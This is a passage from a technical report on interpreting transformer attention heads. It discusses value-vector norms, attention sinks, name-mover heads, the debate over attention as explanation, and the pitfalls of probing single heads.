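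Correcting for vector length matters far more for markers and punctuation than for other tokens. Clark and colleagues found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator, the start marker, full stops and commas. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 of the same Wikipedia passages and found that these tokens generally contribute little. Across all attention heads, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the start marker, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for everything else.

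A position supplies the same vector to every word that attends to it, so all the weights on a given separator within one attention head and one passage multiply the same vector. The correlation of −0.69 must therefore come from differences between heads, between passages and between the two separators in a passage. It mainly means that the heads that attend most to the separator are the ones in which its vector is short. The near-zero correlation for ordinary words makes it unlikely that those heads have shorter vectors for everything.

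Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones. In BERT, a word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. If an attention head gives equal weight to "the" and a rare noun, "the" will usually contribute less to the head's output. Counts of how often attention goes to function words can therefore overstate how much those words contribute. The count Yang and colleagues used on their small GPT-2 models has this problem if those models resemble BERT in this respect.

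Translation is a better test than syntax of whether contributions are more correct than weights. People can mark which German word corresponds to which English one, but nobody knows what the model should be reading for syntax. Kobayashi and colleagues trained translation models and matched each English word to the German word that received the most attention. In the best layer, choosing by contribution instead of by weight lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%, averaged over five training runs. Averaged over all layers, it fell from 68.5% to 60.4%. In some of the corrected errors they print, the largest weight had gone to a token with a short vector.

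A long vector isn't necessarily important, because two long vectors can cancel each other, and even a large head output may be small next to the residual stream it is added to. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the measure to include the residual stream and the rescaling step, and applies it to 32 models of the BERT and RoBERTa families.

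### Attention at rest

An attention head's weights must sum to one at every word, even where the head's function does not apply. In those cases, the head can put most of its weight on a position whose value vector is near zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Clark and colleagues proposed this reading for BERT before anyone had measured the vectors. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the separators, although two tokens out of 128 would get only 1/64 if attention were even. More than 90% of the attention from separators also goes to separators. This counts against the explanation they first considered, that the separator gathers information about the whole passage for later heads to collect, because its attention should then spread over the passage. They also noticed that in the head that links objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly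 attend to the separator.

They then tested the idea with gradients. For each attention weight, they computed how much BERT's training loss would change if that weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for those weights become very small. The formula for the head output shows why:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

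The transformed vector is a factor in the gradient, so a short vector almost guarantees a small gradient. The gradient test and the norm-based analysis therefore largely measure the same thing and should not count as independent support.

Decoders show the same pattern, usually with the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, write that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, goes to the first token. What they measured was the proportion of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average, which was 78.29% of the model's 16,128 attention heads. The first token therefore receives between about 63% and 96% of all attention. The proportion of such heads was lower in the smaller Llama 3.1 models, at 73.49% in the 70-billion-parameter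 model and 45.97% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still receives high attention weights because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Barbero and colleagues examined one head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head outputs almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

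Models seem to rely on their attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start marker always in first position, then removed the marker at test time. The share of heads with a sink fell from 90.84% to 0.05%, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of this increase in loss must come from the unfamiliar input, since these models had never seen a text without the marker. But models trained without a fixed marker also developed sinks, on whatever token came first. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from blending together as information passes through many layers. As evidence, they report almost no sinks in models trained on 128-token texts and many in models trained on longer ones.

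When the scorer ignores special tokens, a treebank score doesn't show how much attention a head gives to the correct word. Suppose a head gives 0.96 of an object's attention to the separator, 0.02 to the verb, and less than that to every other word. The most-attended-word rule counts this as a success, just as it would if the verb had 0.90. Clark and colleagues reported that special tokens had little effect on accuracy, but that result concerns only which word receives the most attention, not how much it receives. A researcher can fix this by also reporting the average weight on the chosen word, or by ranking words by contribution.

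Ignoring attention to the markers also discards evidence about whether a head treats other words the same way as direct objects, which accuracy on direct objects doesn't show. A head that usually attends to the markers and shifts its attention mostly for direct objects is a better candidate for a specialist than one that is active on every word.

In decoders, the sink may be a real word. If a researcher feeds "Cats chase mice" to a model without a start marker, "Cats" may absorb attention from "chase" because it comes first, and the scorer would count this as a correct subject link. Excluding the first word avoids this error, but then the relation can't be scored. Putting a marker in front of the text is a better remedy. In one model that Barbero and colleagues trained without a fixed marker, the sink was about as strong on an added marker (65.10% of heads) as on the first word of plain text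 (65.15%).

### The same pattern with opposite effects

A large contribution can push the model's prediction in either direction. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest case. It examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" 99.3% of the time.

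To find the attention heads responsible for the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", Wang and colleagues replaced what each head sends directly to the output with what it sends for a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, and measured how the preference changed. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the preference. These heads, which they call name movers, give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 increased the preference. These two heads are called negative name movers because they also attend to the name but lower its probability.

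Name movers and negative name movers differ in their value and output matrices. Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position early in the model and passed it through a head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to that name alone. They then checked which words scored highest. For the name movers, the same name was in the top five over 95% of the time across 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the result before checking, and the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads lower the model's confidence in its predictions, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

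Norm-based analysis cannot separate the two groups, because a vector and its negative have the same length. A measure that keeps the direction can:

$$a_{ij}\; f(x_j) \cdot u_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to score the word $w$ at its output. Attending to position $j$ raises the score of $w$ if the product is positive and lowers it if the product is negative, though the model's final rescaling makes this approximate. The measure suits heads in the last layers, which write more or less directly to the output. It can miss the effect of an early head whose output later layers transform before it reaches the model's output.

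Heads with similar attention patterns can also differ in more complex ways than having opposite signs. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B sums that follow an unexpected rule, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the answer that fits the rule is 7. They found six attention heads that attend from the last equals sign to the earlier answers. To see what each head writes, they added its output to the model's computation on a simple copying prompt and recorded which digits became more likely. When the digit to copy was $x$, one head made $x+1$ more likely, and another made every digit larger than $x$ more likely.

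The same problem arises in grammar. Two heads that attend from a verb's position to its subject could have identical treebank scores even if one raises the probability of the verb form that agrees with the subject and the other lowers it.

### Positions that no longer stand for their words

An attention head links positions rather than the words linked in a treebank. In the first layer, each position holds little more than its own word, but in later layers its residual stream also contains information that earlier heads have copied from other positions.

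Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. For each position $j$ and layer $\ell$, they computed how strongly the vector responds to small changes in each input word $i$, as a share of its response to all of them:

$$c_{ij}^{\ell} = \frac{\left\| \partial x_j^{\ell} / \partial x_i^{0} \right\|}{\sum_k \left\| \partial x_j^{\ell} / \partial x_k^{0} \right\|}$$

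| After layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, a position's own word still has about six times the 1.7% share it would have if all 58 tokens had equal shares. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original word from the vector, choosing among the words in the same text. It succeeded for 93% of tokens in the last layer. A vector can therefore still identify its word even when most of the influence on it comes from the context.

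The best attention head for direct objects is in layer 8. When it attends from "mouse" to "chased", the position of "chased" probably still identifies the verb, but it also contains information about nearby words, perhaps including "mouse". The attention pattern doesn't show which of this information the head uses.

Wang and colleagues studied four attention heads in GPT-2 small that attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. These heads send two signals to the name movers, one for the name "John" and a stronger one for the position where "John" first appeared. Their attention patterns alone suggest that they fetch the name. Earlier heads had written the position into the residual stream at the second "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the earlier heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position information was different. The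 effect was at least 88% as large as that of replacing the outputs of the four heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

This problem has no correction as simple as multiplying by a norm. Researchers can trace a late head's input back through earlier layers, as Wang and colleagues did, or make claims about links between words only for early layers. At a minimum, they can describe a late head's pattern as attention to the verb's position, without claiming to know what information the head takes from that position.

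### What a label depends on

The number of attention heads that count as "syntactic" depends heavily on the cut-off. Among the best heads for the 14 relations that Clark and colleagues list, four beat the positional baseline by at least 40 percentage points on at least one relation. Lowering the threshold to 10 points raises the count to seven, and lowering it to 5 raises it to eight, but none of these thresholds is obviously right.

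Low-scoring heads can also matter together. Ye and colleagues selected heads whose replacement changed the model's preference between the two answers by more than 2%. They found that three heads with effects between 1% and 2% also contributed. One suppressed the digit $x$ and another suppressed $x-1$, which helps the model choose $x+1$.

A head's label can change when researchers re-examine it. Wang and colleagues listed three "duplicate token" heads in GPT-2 small, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) recomputed the scores and replaced one of the three heads, 0.10, with head 0.5, which scored highest. For two other labels, they added any unlabelled head that ranked in the top ten, so the size of those groups depends partly on that cutoff.

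A head's average attention weights also depend on the text sample. On a text where one token in a hundred follows an apostrophe, the apostrophe head in Gemma would give the first token about 0.99 of its weight on average, and a researcher would probably classify it as a resting head. On text full of contractions, the same head would look specialized. Treebanks of newspaper prose contain few questions and commands, so a head that responds mainly to those could go unnoticed.

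The second attention head in BERT's layer 8 is the best of the model's 144 heads both for subjects and for words like "because" that introduce a clause. In both cases the word attends to the verb of its clause, so "subject head" describes only part of what the head does. A single label is also too narrow for the layer 4 head that scores best on four relations.

Even when a head's attention rule is clear, how the model uses the result may vary. Induction heads attend from a repeated word to the token that followed it last time, and are known to raise the probability of that token. Wang and colleagues confirmed both behaviours on random sequences. In the sentences about Mary and John, however, these heads mainly signal that "John" has occurred before and where. Other heads move names to the output only when the usual name movers are missing, so their labels depend on the state of the rest of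 the model.

More cautious labels would avoid most of these problems. An attention pattern can support a label such as "attends from objects to their verbs in newspaper text". If a study also reports the cut-off score for labelling a head and the scores of the heads that fell below it, readers can judge how sharply the labelled heads stand out.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

While some researchers were matching attention heads to grammar, others argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation*, using models that were not transformers. In most of their experiments, a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, produced a vector for each word. One attention layer averaged these vectors, and the model made its prediction from the average.

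Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter. The rank correlation between the weights and gradient-based importance averaged only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it averaged 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the lower correlations, because its vector for one word can contain information about all the others. Brunner and colleagues measured the same mixing in BERT.

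Their other test was to change the attention weights and keep everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the model's attention was on the word "waste". They found weights that moved the attention to "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. They found such alternatives for many texts, and shuffling the weights often made little difference. But when a model had detected diabetes in a patient's record, changing the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words were decisive.

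Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the test with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and then searched for new weights separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer one explanation among several, so finding another does not make the first one false.

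"Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) proposed stricter tests. In the first, the models were retrained with all attention weights fixed at equal values. Performance barely fell on two news datasets (on one, the F1 score went from 0.964 to 0.960), so those datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions. On diabetes detection, however, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

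They then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. This partly worked, but the weights could not differ as much as in the text-by-text search without affecting predictions. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old, they gave both to a simple network that processed each word without its context. For diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the alternative ones. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.700 with the alternative ones and 0.863 with equal weights. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the original and alternative weights were equally useful.

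In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter make a good case that trained attention weights contain real information about which words matter, but they acknowledge that this does not show the weights reveal the one true reason for a prediction. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer.

Brunner and colleagues extended the question to transformers with a proof. They call attention weights identifiable if the head output determines them uniquely. The weights in the small example from the start of this report are not identifiable. "Cat" and "mouse" both had the transformed vector (0, 2), so moving weight between them leaves the output unchanged. The same holds for the two determiners, whose vectors were both (0, 0).

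Long texts make such exchanges unavoidable. A change $\tilde{a}$ to one row of weights has no effect on the output if

$$\sum_j \tilde{a}_j\, f(x_j) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0$$

where the second condition keeps the sum of the weights at one. The transformed vectors span at most $d_h$ dimensions, so a text of $n$ tokens leaves at least $n - d_h - 1$ independent ways to change the weights. For BERT, with $d_h = 64$ and 128 tokens, that is 63. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change never makes one negative.

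To correct for this, Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and call the remainder "effective attention". It lacks the peak on the separator in BERT's middle layers, which fits the norm-based results. For inputs shorter than 64 tokens, effective and ordinary attention are generally identical. Most single sentences in a treebank are shorter than that, so the problem hardly affects parsing scores for BERT, but it is more serious for coreference in long documents.

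Later work narrowed the claim. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof ignores the limited size of the key vectors, which restricts the weights a head can produce. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts that the problem is real for fairly long inputs, but points out that effective attention is no longer a set of proportions that sum to one, and proposes a version that is.

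Much of this dispute is about which words led to a particular prediction, which is a separate question from whether attention heads have linguistic functions. The claim that a head links objects to verbs describes a regularity in its attention weights over thousands of sentences, and it remains true even if other weights would have produced the same predictions. A low correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance does not refute the claim either, because a verb can be the right grammatical partner of an object and have little to do with whether a review is positive. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) is even further from the question of function, since it reports tests of whether attention-based explanations increase people's trust in a model.

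Altering attention weights gives some evidence about whether a model uses a head's pattern. In Jain and Wallace's models, the classifier received all its information about the text through one attention layer, yet shuffling the attention weights often changed the predictions little. A single transformer head has much less control over the prediction because information can also travel through other heads and the residual stream, so a striking pattern in one head is even weaker evidence that the prediction depends on that pattern.

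The equal-weights test carries over well to individual attention heads. A researcher could set one head's attention weights to equal values, leave its value and output matrices unchanged, and count how many more minimal pairs the model gets wrong. This isolates the effect of the attention pattern, whereas removing the whole head would test the pattern and the matrices together. If accuracy stays the same, the model does not need the pattern for those sentences, however closely the pattern matches a treebank.

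The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations also applies to treebank scores, which measure a form of plausibility: agreement with linguists' annotations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, read the whole dispute as an argument for intervening on attention heads. This goes further than Wiegreffe and Pinter, who left the dispute open until researchers specify which kind of explanation they want. The claim that a model uses an attention head to process direct objects requires a faithful explanation, which a treebank score cannot provide.

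## Training a probe on a single head

To find out what information an attention head passes on, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the head's output. They run the model on labelled text with the model's weights frozen, save the head's output for each example, and train the probe on these outputs. If the probe is accurate on new text, information about the labelled property is present in the head's output.

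### Setting up the probe

A researcher can train a probe on a head's outputs, which suit questions about one word, or on its attention weights, which suit questions about a pair of words. For example, the tenth attention head in BERT's layer 8 attends from objects to their verbs. To test whether it also marks the objects as objects, a researcher would use the head's outputs. A probe can also combine either input with information about the words themselves.

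An attention head produces an output at every position, so the researcher must also choose which outputs to give the probe. For objects, the natural choice is the output at the word itself. No single position is the obvious choice for properties of a whole sentence, such as its tense, so studies use the output at a marker, the output at the last token or an average over several tokens.

How much a good score means depends on the property being probed. "Mouse" is a noun in almost any sentence, so a probe can learn its part of speech from the word alone. Whether it is the object of a verb depends on the sentence, so the probe needs information about the context.

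The usual classifier is logistic regression, which gives each label $c$ a probability:

$$P(c \mid o_i) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot o_i + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot o_i + b_{c'})}$$

Training sets the vector $w_c$ and the number $b_c$ for each label. With a head output of 64 numbers, the probe has 130 parameters for two labels and 65,000 for a thousand. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used a simpler classifier that averages the training vectors for each label and assigns a new vector to the nearest average. It reached accuracies of up to 0.92 on single attention heads, though Quirke cautions that this does not show that the model uses the information. Larger classifiers can find patterns that these simple ones miss, but they are also better at memorising, which control tasks can detect.

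The researcher divides the data into one part for training the probe, another for choosing settings and attention heads, and a third for computing the reported score. Examples from the same source should stay in the same part. If two questions about one story are in different parts, the probe may score well by relying on details specific to that story.

### One probe for every attention head

Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, trained logistic regression probes on the output of every attention head in seven models: GPT, GPT-2, two sizes of BERT and three sizes of ELECTRA, an encoder that learns by spotting replaced words. The models had between 48 and 384 attention heads, and each head output 64 numbers. The probes predicted ten properties of whole sentences, with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences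 for each property. They read the output at the start marker for BERT and ELECTRA, and at the last token for GPT and GPT-2, because that is the only position from which a decoder can attend to the full sentence.

Jo and Myaeng plotted the accuracies as heatmaps with one cell per attention head. Sentence length and syntactic tree depth were easier to predict from the lower layers. The middle layers were better for predicting subject number (singular or plural) and detecting swapped clauses. The upper layers were better for detecting swapped neighbouring words and replaced words. A few heads in BERT predicted subject number well, compared with many in GPT and GPT-2.

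Jo and Myaeng connect these layers with a progression from syntax to meaning, but they group the tasks inconsistently. When they describe the maps, they treat subject number and swapped clauses as roughly syntactic and swapped words as more semantic. When they later compute a syntactic and a semantic score for each attention head, they put all three tasks in the opposite group. The differences between layers hold for the individual tasks, but they are weak evidence for a division between syntax and meaning.

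Attention heads that do well on one group of tasks tend to do well on the other. Jo and Myaeng conclude that individual attention heads handle both kinds of information in a balanced way. A simpler possibility is that some attention heads bring a lot of information of every kind to the start marker and others bring little. Either way, the result is a reason not to name an attention head after the one property someone tested it for.

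They then chose the 12 attention heads of BERT-base with the highest validation accuracy for each task, joined their outputs, and trained a new probe on the result. Each head outputs 64 numbers, so the new probe's input has 768, the same as a probe trained on a layer's vector. The table gives the probes' accuracies for BERT-base as percentages.

| Property | Labels | Last layer | Best layer | Best 12 attention heads |
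|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 6 | 58.0 | 87.8 | 95.0 |
| Which word the sentence contains | 1,000 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 73.1 |
| Tree depth | 8 | 29.8 | 31.7 | 38.3 |
| Top-level phrases | 20 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 2 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| Tense of main verb | 2 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Number of subject | 2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Number of object | 2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 83.4 |
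| Replaced noun or verb | 2 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| Swapped clauses | 2 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 74.6 |

The 12 attention heads beat the best layer on every task. Luck cannot explain this, because Jo and Myaeng chose the heads on validation data and the standard error on 10,000 test sentences is at most half a percentage point. They report a median gain of 19.22% over the best layer, but their full results for BERT, GPT and GPT-2 reproduce that figure only as the relative gain over the *last* layer. The median relative gain over the best layer is about 12%.

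The source of the gain is also unclear, because the 12 attention heads can come from any layer while the competing probe reads only one. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of using individual heads from that of reading several layers. Testing 12 randomly chosen heads would have helped to distinguish the two. Jo and Myaeng also used no control task or randomly initialised model, so the scores do not show how much of the probes' performance depends on what the model learned in training.

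The largest gain, on word content, may have little to do with grammar. Clark and colleagues found that some of BERT's attention heads, especially in the lower layers, typically put no more than 10% of their weight on any one word. Attention from the start marker is also very broad in the last layer, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, as if it were spread evenly over about 49 tokens. When attention is this broad, a head's output is roughly an average of the sentence's word vectors. A probe could plausibly recognise a word in that average without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

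Reading a head's output only at the start marker further limits what the maps show. The attention head that links objects to verbs attends mostly to the separator when it is at words other than nouns. If it also does so at the start marker, its output there is nearly empty, and its cell on the map is dark even though the head is active at every object. A dark cell therefore means that a head brings little information about the property to that one position. The choice of position also complicates the comparison between BERT and GPT, since the start marker in BERT and the final word or full stop in GPT may hold different information.

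None of this matters much for building a better classifier, which needs only useful inputs, whatever functions the attention heads have in the model. Jo and Myaeng fine-tuned BERT-large with its best attention heads as input to the classifier, and accuracy at recognising paraphrases rose from 84.6% to 87.7%. The same method was slightly worse than the usual one on a test of sentence similarity.

Probes on newer models have also done better when the attention heads are kept separate. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to tell which relation, such as parent and child, connects two named entities. They used five examples of each of five relations. The probes read the model just before it produced the second name. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the separate contributions of the attention heads was right 91.09% of the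 time, against 86.79% for a probe on the whole attention output. In Qwen3 4B, the figures were 89.66% and 75.06%. Here too the comparison is uneven, because the method first selects the 3,000 most useful numbers per relation, and separate attention heads provide many more to select from.

Popovič and Färber's probe reads many attention heads jointly, but because it is linear, they can divide its decision among them. If $x_m$ is one input number and $\Delta W_m$ is the difference between its weight for the predicted relation and its average weight for the competing relations, the share of attention head $h$ is

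$$\text{HeadScore}_h = \sum_{m \in h} \Delta W_m\, x_m$$

A high score means that the probe relied on that attention head. Popovič and Färber stress that the score explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. They also tried using only what the attention heads took from the last token of the first name. Accuracy in Llama fell to 64.59%, which means that much of the information about the relation came from other tokens.

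### A probe on all the attention patterns at once

The probe that Clark and colleagues trained on attention weights is a small parser that, for each word, gives every other word a probability of being its governor. For a dependent $d$ and a possible governor $g$, the simpler version adds up the weights between them in both directions over all 144 attention heads of BERT-base:

$$p(g \mid d) \propto \exp\left( \sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, a^k_{gd} + u_k\, a^k_{dg} \right)$$

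Here $a^k_{gd}$ is the attention weight from $g$ to $d$ in head $k$. Training sets only the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$ and leaves BERT unchanged.

This version must trust each attention head equally for every pair of words, although the attention head that is best for determiners is of little use for objects. The second version lets the trust depend on the words. It uses GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers regardless of context:

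$$p(g \mid d) \propto \exp\left( \sum_{k=1}^{144} W_k (v_g \oplus v_d)\, a^k_{gd} + U_k (v_g \oplus v_d)\, a^k_{dg} \right)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the two word vectors end to end, and $W_k$ and $U_k$ each turn the result into one number. For "the" and "cat", the probe can learn to give a large weight to the determiner specialist. This extra flexibility requires many parameters. With GloVe vectors of 300 numbers, a common size, the probe would have 172,800.

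Clark and colleagues tested both on the Penn Treebank and compared them with several baselines.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Always choose the next word to the right | 26 UAS |
| Attention of a randomly initialised BERT, with GloVe | 30 UAS |
| GloVe and the distance between the words, no attention | 58 UAS |
| Attention only | 61 UAS |
| Attention with GloVe | 77 UAS |
| Structural probe on BERT's hidden vectors | 80 UUAS |

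The randomly initialised BERT kept its trained word and position vectors, but all its other weights were random. Its score of 30 is an easy baseline to beat, so the trained model's lead over it is less impressive than it looks. The formula suggests why the baseline is weak. Random weights probably give nearly even attention, so every $a^k$ is close to $1/n$ in a sentence of $n$ words. The exponent then splits into a part that depends only on $g$ and a part that depends only on $d$. The second part is the same for every candidate governor and cancels out. The probe can therefore learn that verbs are often governors, but not that "the" belongs with a noun or that governors tend to be nearby.

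The baseline network, which used GloVe vectors and the distances between words, scored 58. The best attention probe made 45% fewer errors than this baseline. The attention-only probe scored 61 without direct access to the words. These results are good evidence that BERT's attention patterns contain a lot of syntactic information.

The probe's score of 77 does not show that any particular attention head encodes the syntax, because the probe combines many heads and switches between them depending on the words. The trained weights are also a poor guide to how much each head contributes. If two heads had identical attention patterns, only the sum of their weights would affect the predictions, so training could give the weight to either head or split it between them.

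Similar attention heads seem to be common in current models. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear combination of five other heads, mostly in the same layer, explains an average of 76% of the variance in a head's key vectors. This is indirect evidence about Clark's probe, because the study examined keys in larger decoders, not attention weights in BERT. It also found that the value matrices of different heads overlap very little, so head outputs may be less interchangeable than attention patterns.

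Applied to one attention head, the attention-only probe has just two parameters. If $w$ is zero and $u$ is positive, it picks the word that the dependent attends to most, which is the same rule originally used to score single heads. It would be more useful to retrain the probe on the other 143 heads and measure how far the score falls. The drop would show what the omitted head adds to the rest, but it could be close to zero even for a head that does specialize, if another head does nearly the same thing.

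### The structural probe as a comparison

The last row of the table comes from a different kind of probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed to test whether a layer's hidden vectors contain whole trees. They define the distance between two words in a tree as the number of links on the path between them. In "The cat chased the mouse", "cat" is one link from "chased" and two from "mouse". The probe consists of a single matrix $B$, which transforms the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words so that the squared distance between them matches the tree distance:

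$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \left(B(h_i - h_j)\right)^{\top} \left(B(h_i - h_j)\right)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the difference between the two distances over all pairs of words:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{\text{tree}}(i,j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

The sum runs over sentences $s$, and $|s|$ is the number of words in $s$. For a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning compute the distance between every pair of words and link the words with the minimum spanning tree, the tree with the smallest total distance.

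BERT-base scored 79.8 UUAS at layer 7. A baseline that links each word to the next scored 48.9, and the strongest baseline, a recurrent network with random weights on top of word vectors, scored 59.8. Giving the matrix $B$ more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement.

A range of 64 to 128 dimensions is the size of one or two head outputs in BERT, but the syntax may come from more than one or two heads, because a hidden vector accumulates the output of every component up to its layer. The structural probe finds the part of the vector that best fits the syntax tree, but it doesn't show which components produced that part.

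Clark and colleagues took the similar scores of 77 and 80 as a sign that BERT's vectors contain little syntax that its attention patterns lack. They call the comparison rough, because the structural probe reads one layer, ignores the direction of links and learns distances instead of governors. The scoring alone also makes a large difference, since chaining each word to the next scores 26 in Clark's table and 48.9 in Hewitt and Manning's, although the links are essentially the same. The probes' inputs differ too, because the attention probe that scored 77 also receives separate word vectors. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that BERT's vectors and attention patterns contain equal amounts of syntax.

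In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay about the method, Hewitt notes that a probe can only show whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a form that the probe can extract, not settle whether the model has learned it. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that the structural probe's accuracy falls when linked words are far apart in the sentence or deep in the syntax tree.

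### Layer averages in recent probes

Researchers still train probes on the output of a single attention head. *Activations as Features* (2025), a study of automatic essay scoring, trains one linear probe for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B. Other recent studies give the probe more than the head's own output, which makes the probe's score harder to interpret.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, looked for attention heads responsible for eight functions, including retrieval, calculation and syntactic understanding. They used GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one function and checked by human annotators. As the model answered, they recorded every attention head's output at the five most important tokens of the answer and averaged the five vectors. They then attached to each attention head's vector $\bar{x}_l^m$ the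 average over all $M$ attention heads in its layer:

$$\bar{x}_l^{m\prime} = [\,\bar{x}_l^m \,;\; \bar{x}_l\,], \qquad \bar{x}_l = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bar{x}_l^m$$

They gave the classifier the average because functions may vary with depth. But a given attention head is always in the same layer, so the average mainly adds information about the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

The effect is clearest in a companion study of models that process both images and text, *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The study attached the same layer average but trained a separate linear probe for each attention head and function. It used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing scores 50%, and ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy.

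In a hypothetical layer with 32 attention heads, only one head carries the number of the subject. In one coordinate, it outputs 1 for plural and −1 for singular, while the other 31 output 0. The layer average in that coordinate is then 1/32 or −1/32. A linear probe needs only the sign, so a probe on any of the other 31 heads can be right every time by reading the average. Probes on all 32 heads would score 100%, and an accuracy map would make the whole layer appear to encode subject number.

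Real outputs are noisier, but any probe that includes the average should do at least about as well as a probe on the average alone, so all the attention heads in a layer share a minimum score. In Jiang and colleagues' main example, fewer than 7% of attention heads scored above 0.9, so the average alone cannot produce a score that high in most layers. It could still account for much of the difference between 0.5 and 0.9.

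In *Cognitive Mirrors*, the layer average causes a different problem, because Ma and colleagues did not train a probe for each attention head. They trained one network with a hidden layer on all the attention heads together. The average adds no information there, since the network already receives every output from which it is computed. The network's accuracy, between 75% and 85% depending on the model, belongs to all the attention heads jointly. To get a score for each one, Ma and colleagues multiplied its input by the gradient of the network's score for a function $c$, and averaged over the examples:

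$$\text{importance}(h, c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} z_{h,n} \cdot \nabla_{z_{h,n}} s_c$$

Here $z_{h,n}$ is the input from attention head $h$ in example $n$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $s_c$ is the network's score for $c$.

Every attention head's input includes a copy of the layer average. If the probe network detects the subject's number through those copies, 31 heads get credit for information that comes from the remaining one. The size of the probe network makes the division of credit even less certain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's hidden layer alone has about 33.5 million weights, trained on a few thousand examples. Many different weight settings would fit that data, and they may credit different heads.

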